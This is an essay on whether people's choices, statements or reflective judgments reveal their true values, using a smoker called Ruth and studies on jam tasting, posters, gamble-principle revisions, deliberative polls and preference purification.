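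People can make even large errors of this kind and still choose what they say they value. A woman who overestimates how happy a promotion would make her will say she wants it and also apply for it. What she says and what she chooses differ when she makes the forecast in one state and the choice in another. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a study of moral dilemmas, describes this as a gap between "hot" and "cold" states, in which people mispredict how their feelings will affect what they prefer and do.

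A person can also foresee the craving correctly and still give in to it. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which people who felt torn between what they wanted and what they should do found justifications for indulging themselves. Ruth might decide that she has earned a packet after a hard week. Her need for an excuse suggests that she still accepts the standard she is breaking.

Some people lack the opportunity to choose what they want, so they choose the best option they can get, which may be very different. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, based on 14,487 people, found that people who were more desirable as partners set higher standards and came closer to meeting them. This doesn't show that less desirable people cared less about their ideals. Income matters in a similar way, and Sheeran and Webb report that socioeconomic status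 appears to affect how well people's intentions predict their actions.

### The last apple

All the comparisons so far check people's statements against their choices, treating a real purchase or a real shock as the truth. But choices also need interpreting, as the economist Amartya Sen showed with the example of a dinner guest. When one apple is left in the bowl, she doesn't take it because taking the last one would be rude. If there were two, she would take one. Someone who saw only her choices would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple when there is one in the bowl, but prefers an apple to nothing when there are two. Her preferences look inconsistent, although she likes apples and dislikes being rude in both cases.

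Sen concluded in 1993 that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking beyond them, to her aims or the norms she follows. For example, someone who takes an apple when there are two but declines the last one may seem inconsistent if we ignore manners. A defender of revealed preference can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so the choices are consistent. But he has to understand something about manners to know that he should distinguish the options by the number of apples left rather than by, say, the colour of the bowl.

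In a 1977 paper, Sen distinguished acting for one's own benefit from acting out of *commitment*, as when someone keeps a promise that she knows will leave her worse off. We need to know her motive before we can say whether her choice shows what she wanted for herself.

People's choices depend on their beliefs as much as their motives. Suppose Ruth switches to a "light" cigarette brand because she wrongly thinks it is safer. She is acting out of concern for her health, but the shop's records show only that she bought another packet of cigarettes.

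### One cigarette, two explanations

Even when we know what someone believes about the world, the same choice can have more than one explanation. Suppose a cigarette gives 6 units of pleasure now and does 10 units of harm later. Ruth halves everything that happens later, so she counts the harm as 5 and smokes:

6 − (½ × 10) = 1

Her friend Karl gives the future full weight, but the harm matters less to him, and he values it at only 5. He smokes too:

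6 − 5 = 1

An observer who sees Ruth and Karl both light up can't tell how they differ. We might think Ruth is short-sighted and Karl is doing what he wants, and so advise Ruth to stop and leave Karl alone.

We can distinguish them by asking each to decide today whether to smoke tomorrow. For Ruth, the pleasure is now in the future as well, so she halves both amounts:

(½ × 6) − (½ × 10) = −2

Ruth plans not to smoke. Karl's sum is still 6 − 5 = 1, so he plans to smoke. Researchers use this pattern to recognise a person with two competing sets of preferences, and it seems to show that Ruth's real values are against smoking.

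Ruth could also give the same answers for a different reason. Suppose that, like Karl, she gives the future full weight and values the harm at 5, but when she isn't craving a cigarette, she can't properly imagine how good it will be and puts the pleasure at 3 instead of 6.

| | Smoking now | Planning for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if she halves whatever comes later | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
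| Ruth, if she underrates tomorrow's pleasure | 6 − 5 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Karl | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The first two rows have identical numbers but opposite interpretations. If Ruth halves the value of future outcomes, her plan expresses her values and smoking the cigarette is the mistake. If she instead underrates the pleasure of smoking when she plans, the reverse is true. In either case she might pay a friend to hide the packet, because she would believe in her plan when she made it. We can infer her values from her plan only if we assume that she judges more clearly when she plans than when she smokes.

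That assumption is often reasonable, particularly about smoking, but less so about a man who plans every January to give up seeing his friends so that he can work more, and is seeing them again every February.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Watching Ruth for longer would help rule out some explanations, but more than one would always remain. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), while studying whether a machine could learn what people want by observing them. They describe behaviour as the product of a set of goals and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those goals into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals.

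So, judging only by her smoking, Ruth might want to smoke and pursue that desire perfectly. She might also have no goals and just be going through the motions, or she might hate smoking and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Even if we knew what she would do in every possible situation, we couldn't rule out any of these.

The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They are about as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs little more than a description of what Ruth does. The explanation most of us would give, that she cares about her lungs but is weak when a craving comes, is likely to be more complicated because it has to describe both her goals and her particular weaknesses.

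They conclude that an observer has to assume which actions are mistakes, because he can't work this out from behaviour alone. Listening to Ruth as well as watching her doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

People constantly make assumptions about what others want. When Ruth swears at herself as she lights a cigarette, her sister assumes Ruth wishes she weren't smoking. The swearing doesn't prove it, but her sister has sworn at herself in the same tone and knows what she herself meant.

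## Does reflection bring people closer to their values?

When Ruth's sister hears her swear at a cigarette, she guesses what Ruth would say about smoking if she were calm and knew the facts. Many philosophers judge both what people say and what they choose by answers of this kind. This standard is useful only if careful thought brings people closer to their values, and in some experiments it seems to have moved them further away.

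### Fitting principles to cases

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of inference. They give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and a conclusion if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied this idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with the judgments she trusts most, leaving out any she made while upset or with something to gain. She looks for principles that would account for them, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less sure of, until her principles and judgments all fit together. In the "wide" version she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, so that she does more than make her initial opinions consistent.

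Suppose Ruth believes three things:

- She should turn down a better-paid job on night shifts, because it would damage her health.
- She was right to sit up with her dying mother every night for months, although that damaged her health just as much.
- If some harm to her health is bad enough to rule out one plan, it is bad enough to rule out any other.

Ruth can consistently hold any two of these beliefs, but not all three. She could conclude that she should have left her mother alone at night, or that her health is no reason to refuse the job. More likely she will drop the third belief and decide that her reason for damaging her health matters. She would then have to admit that "Health matters most to me" was too simple, although she has learned no new facts.

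Richard Brandt objected that a person who starts with prejudices can end up with a well-organised set of prejudices. He wanted to test people's desires against the facts instead.

### What a better-informed self would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant information available. By this test, a smoker's desire for cigarettes is rational, however bad smoking is for her, unless it would fade once she had pictured lung disease vividly and often enough.

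But what a fully informed person wants for herself may be no use to someone who lacks the information. Ruth may need a map, even though she wouldn't want one if she knew every street in the city. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want. His example was a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk because he doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

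Lewis also relied on desires about desires. He thought that to value something is to want to want it, and he defined values as what people would value under ideal conditions, which meant imagining the thing as fully as possible. To judge quitting smoking this way, Ruth would have to imagine going without her evening cigarette as well as losing her morning cough.

Under all these theories, a person can be wrong about what is good for her, but some version of herself, not her doctor, decides what is good for her. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend such theories as a promising basis for giving machines goals.

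### Could anyone know enough to judge?

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could take in everything she would need to know. To compare a nun's life with a racing driver's, an informed Ruth would presumably have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lived them one after the other, her memories of racing would change what the convent was like for her. Some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, such as the life of someone who has never left an isolated religious community. Sobel considered giving her amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But she would still recall them as one particular person, and a cautious person may recall a race very differently from a reckless person.

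A defender can reply that most decisions don't require knowledge of every possible life. To decide whether to give up smoking, Ruth needs to know the medical risks, how bad withdrawal is and how long it lasts, and many former smokers know this. The reply is less convincing when the choice would change what she cares about, as having a child might.

The informed Ruth might also have little in common with the actual one. Sobel worried that someone with so much experience might see her ordinary life much as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and might not want it to continue. Rosati later suggested limiting the ideal conditions to those whose authority the person would accept on ordinary reflection. Ruth would probably listen to a version of herself who had read the medical evidence and slept well, but she has much less reason to listen to one who had lived many other lives.

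Rosati's limit doesn't address the problem of order. If Ruth starts with the job and her rule about harm, she may feel committed to both by the time she thinks of her mother, and conclude that nursing her was a mistake. If she starts with her mother, she may end up taking the job. She could finish calm, informed and consistent either way. She could keep reviewing her beliefs in different orders until the order stopped mattering, but that might never happen. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged philosophers to think longer about moral dilemmas, the order of the cases still influenced their judgments just as much.

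### Reasons for liking jam

Brandt assumed that paying closer attention to what one wants, and why, improves the result. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) found that it can make people's preferences worse, at least by the standards of experts. In the first study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, before everyone rated the jams. The ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with the experts', with a correlation of 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for students who gave reasons. These figures come from Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which relies on a popular book by Jonah Lehrer.

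In the second study, 243 students chose courses for the following term. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. The study compared their choices with "expert" opinion, which came from students who had evaluated the courses. Both groups' choices matched this opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Someone who prefers the jam that experts rank last isn't mistaken if she enjoys it, so Wilson and Schooler's result can't show that thinking about reasons led people away from their own tastes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues accepted this point in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and judged choices by people's later satisfaction rather than by expert rankings.

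They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, two captioned photographs of cats, and a cartoon of animals in a balloon. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter threw these answers away. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Afterwards, while the experimenter was out of the room, each woman picked a poster to keep. The posters were rolled up with the picture inside, so nobody could see which one she had taken.

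Of the women who had given no reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were about 0.7 standard deviations less satisfied.

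Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a poster of a cat on a rope than what is beautiful about one of water lilies. People then give too much weight to the features they mentioned and change their minds to match their reasons. Over the following weeks they go back to their usual weighting, and they are left with a poster they wouldn't normally have chosen.

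That explanation fits the change in choices better than it fits the drop in satisfaction. Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons (−0.10 versus 0.23, on a scale where the average is about zero). Perhaps some of them took the painting they liked less, or perhaps having to justify a choice makes it slightly less satisfying. Because only 40 women were interviewed by telephone, the real difference in satisfaction could be anywhere from very small to very large.

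Others have found that the effect of giving reasons depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements, an intuitive task, but better at estimating facts, an analytical one. The effect also depends on how much people know about the subject. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of people who knew a lot.

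The jam and poster studies concern putting one's reasons into words, so they don't show that people should avoid thinking. Ruth can think about a flat by walking round it again or by imagining a winter there, without explaining to anyone why she likes it. Replications have often failed to support some psychologists' claim that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after deliberating, including those reported in *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) and *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*.

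### Showing people their contradictions

People can also reflect by comparing their choices with a principle they accept. The statistician Leonard Savage did this in the 1950s, after making two choices that broke a principle in his own theory. The choices are easiest to understand by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
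| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 is certain, but prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and Savage at first did too. Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first eleven tickets can make a difference, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical. Once Savage saw this, he switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

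Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They described six principles of rational choice to 110 people, mostly students, and asked whether they wanted each principle applied to their choices or preferred to choose for themselves. One principle was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. About 85% wanted each principle applied. Only about 10% wanted this for deliberately silly opposites, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A.

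The participants then chose between gambles that tempted them to break the principles. For example, someone might choose a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10, but choose the 20% chance of $10 when a 20% chance of $7 was also available. The $7 gamble is plainly worse than the $10 gamble, which makes the $10 gamble look good. People who had endorsed a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

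Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each case where their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. Participants could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do neither, and real money depended on their answers.

| Principle | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
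| Removing an option nobody chose shouldn't matter | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Savage's principle (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with better odds of winning more (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| The silly opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the principle.)

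In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) explicitly based a similar experiment on the philosophers' idea that a person's values are what she would want after full deliberation. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, presenting the same risks in different ways. A student might choose the safer plan when a diagram showed the risks in two stages, but the riskier one when it showed only the final odds. The researchers then showed the student both choices side by side and asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ.

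Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks after the first. They revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the pairs that were already consistent, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked. By the end of the second session, inconsistent answers had fallen from 22% of those possible to 8%, and violations of transitivity from 38% to 5%. The researchers found no systematic change in how much risk students were willing to take on average, although their estimates were imprecise. The students seem to have corrected some answers that were too cautious and others that were too risky.

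### How far the revisions can be trusted

Later work has weakened the case that breaking these principles is generally a mistake. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one principle at a time. People revised their choices to fit a real principle significantly more often than to fit its silly opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the one about removing an option. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans for the principle about removing an option. The effect remained but was much smaller. People who had broken the principle brought an average of 21% of their violations into line with it, compared with 7% for its opposite.

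Reflection did less to bring people's choices into line with Savage's principle. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people Savage's argument along with the argument against it, and most of those who had broken the principle kept their choices. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse found the same in two larger studies published in 2024 and 2025.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly opposites had made the real principles look better than they were. They left out the opposites and displayed the gambles so that participants could see what they might regret. In one choice, the columns give the chance of each result.

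| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. According to the dominance principle, everyone should take the first. But in one possible outcome, someone who takes the first gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid her €30. She may reasonably want to avoid that.

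Herweg and colleagues ran this version with 237 people in Bonn. They called a violation a mistake if the person finally endorsed the principle and changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she finally rejected the principle and still broke it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. The exception was dominance, where mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

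Nielsen and Rehbeck allowed people to revise their choices only if they had endorsed the principle, which left out those most likely to reject it. Herweg and colleagues made the reasons for rejecting it easy to see. Either procedure may have influenced people's decisions somewhat. The results conflict even on transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually changed their choices to satisfy it, whereas in Herweg and colleagues' Bonn experiment, significantly more of the violations were intentional than mistaken.

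### Weekends of discussion

People can also reflect together. In a *deliberative poll*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring some of them together for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in moderated small groups, and question experts. They then answer the same survey again.

At the first national deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, 301 people discussed crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. This is a large change in beliefs about what works, but people can change those beliefs while caring just as much as before about safety and punishment. Many changes in deliberative polls may similarly bring the policies people support closer to their values by correcting their factual beliefs,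 much as Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he knew the facts.

Opinions may also shift because of friendly company, persuasive experts or events in the news. To rule out the news as the cause, *America in One Room* compared 523 voters who deliberated in 2019 with 844 who only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats who deliberated moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. But the comparison can't show whether the arguments or the company moved them.

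A 2002 poll in and around New Haven separated the effect of discussion from that of the rest of the weekend. Half the participants discussed the local airport first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The other half did the reverse, and both groups were surveyed between the two discussions. Discussion barely affected opinions on the airport, which people had argued about for years, but had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had thought about. This fits Wilson's finding about political knowledge. People who have already thought about a question have less left to work out, and they may also be more inclined to defend their existing view.

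### The chooser inside

Economists often treat a person's inconsistent choices as errors, work out what she would have chosen without the errors, and call this her true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this procedure *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that it assumes a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner chooser's mind is supposed to work.

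In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money treated it as worth $3.12. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Similarly, when a student chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, we can't tell whether the choice or the price is mistaken.

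In another experiment, office workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, than just after lunch. Most of us would call the afternoon choice the mistake, perhaps only because we think people should eat healthy food.

Better reasoning may not settle which choice is right. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, a person with ordinary human feelings and perfect powers of reasoning. In a cafeteria, he wants cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows exactly why this happens, but he has made no error of logic or fact that he could correct, so he may go on wanting whichever is in front.

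They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made one, because everyone agrees that cheaper is better when nothing else differs. In the mug and snack cases, there is no such agreed ranking of the options.

Defenders of purification deny that it requires an inner chooser. Benjamin and colleagues cite Hausman's view that a purified preference is an account of what matters most to a person, which she can confirm or dispute. Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification depends on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not on the quality of reasoning in some hidden part of her.

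These replies are good enough to justify asking a person to resolve her own contradictions, as the revision experiments did, but not to justify resolving them for her. A planner who sees that a worker's choices conflict, because she wants apples after lunch and chocolate at five o'clock, can't tell from that alone which she would give up, or whether she would want to give up either.

### Finding a value or making one

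Suppose Ruth spends a weekend thinking about work and health, and decides that health comes first. She may have discovered a priority she already had, or she may have formed one where she had none before. The two would probably feel much the same to her.

To test whether reflection uncovers values people already hold, researchers could randomly assign some people to start with cases about work and others with cases about illness, then give everyone time to reconsider their answers. If the starting point made no lasting difference, the conclusions would seem to depend on something people had before the study. If the groups settled on different answers and kept them, at least some participants would have had no single answer to discover. The experiments on gambles hint at the second result, since two ways of presenting similar principles led to very different verdicts. But those experiments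 also used different gambles and different people, so the presentation may not explain the difference.

A value that existed before the weekend should also have shown in what Ruth did and felt before then. Researchers could have her make a hundred choices between jobs with different hours, pay and stress, and estimate how much weight she gives each, as Morris and colleagues did with homes. If her answer on Sunday matched those weights better than her answer on Friday did, she would have learned something about herself. This kind of test could mislead for smoking, because habit may have overridden her concern for her health for years. Researchers could then look for failed attempts to quit and relief on days when she smoked less.

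Researchers could also wait until Ruth had forgotten her reasons. The women who justified their choice of poster seem to have returned to their old tastes within a month, which suggests that their reasons neither revealed a preference nor created a lasting one. If Ruth still put health first a year later, that would rule out a passing effect of the weekend. It wouldn't show that she had held this priority beforehand, because people also stick to new decisions and may come to believe reasons they first invented to explain a moral judgment.

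If Ruth did create the priority over the weekend, she could not have correctly told an interviewer on Friday which mattered more, however honest she was and however well she knew herself.
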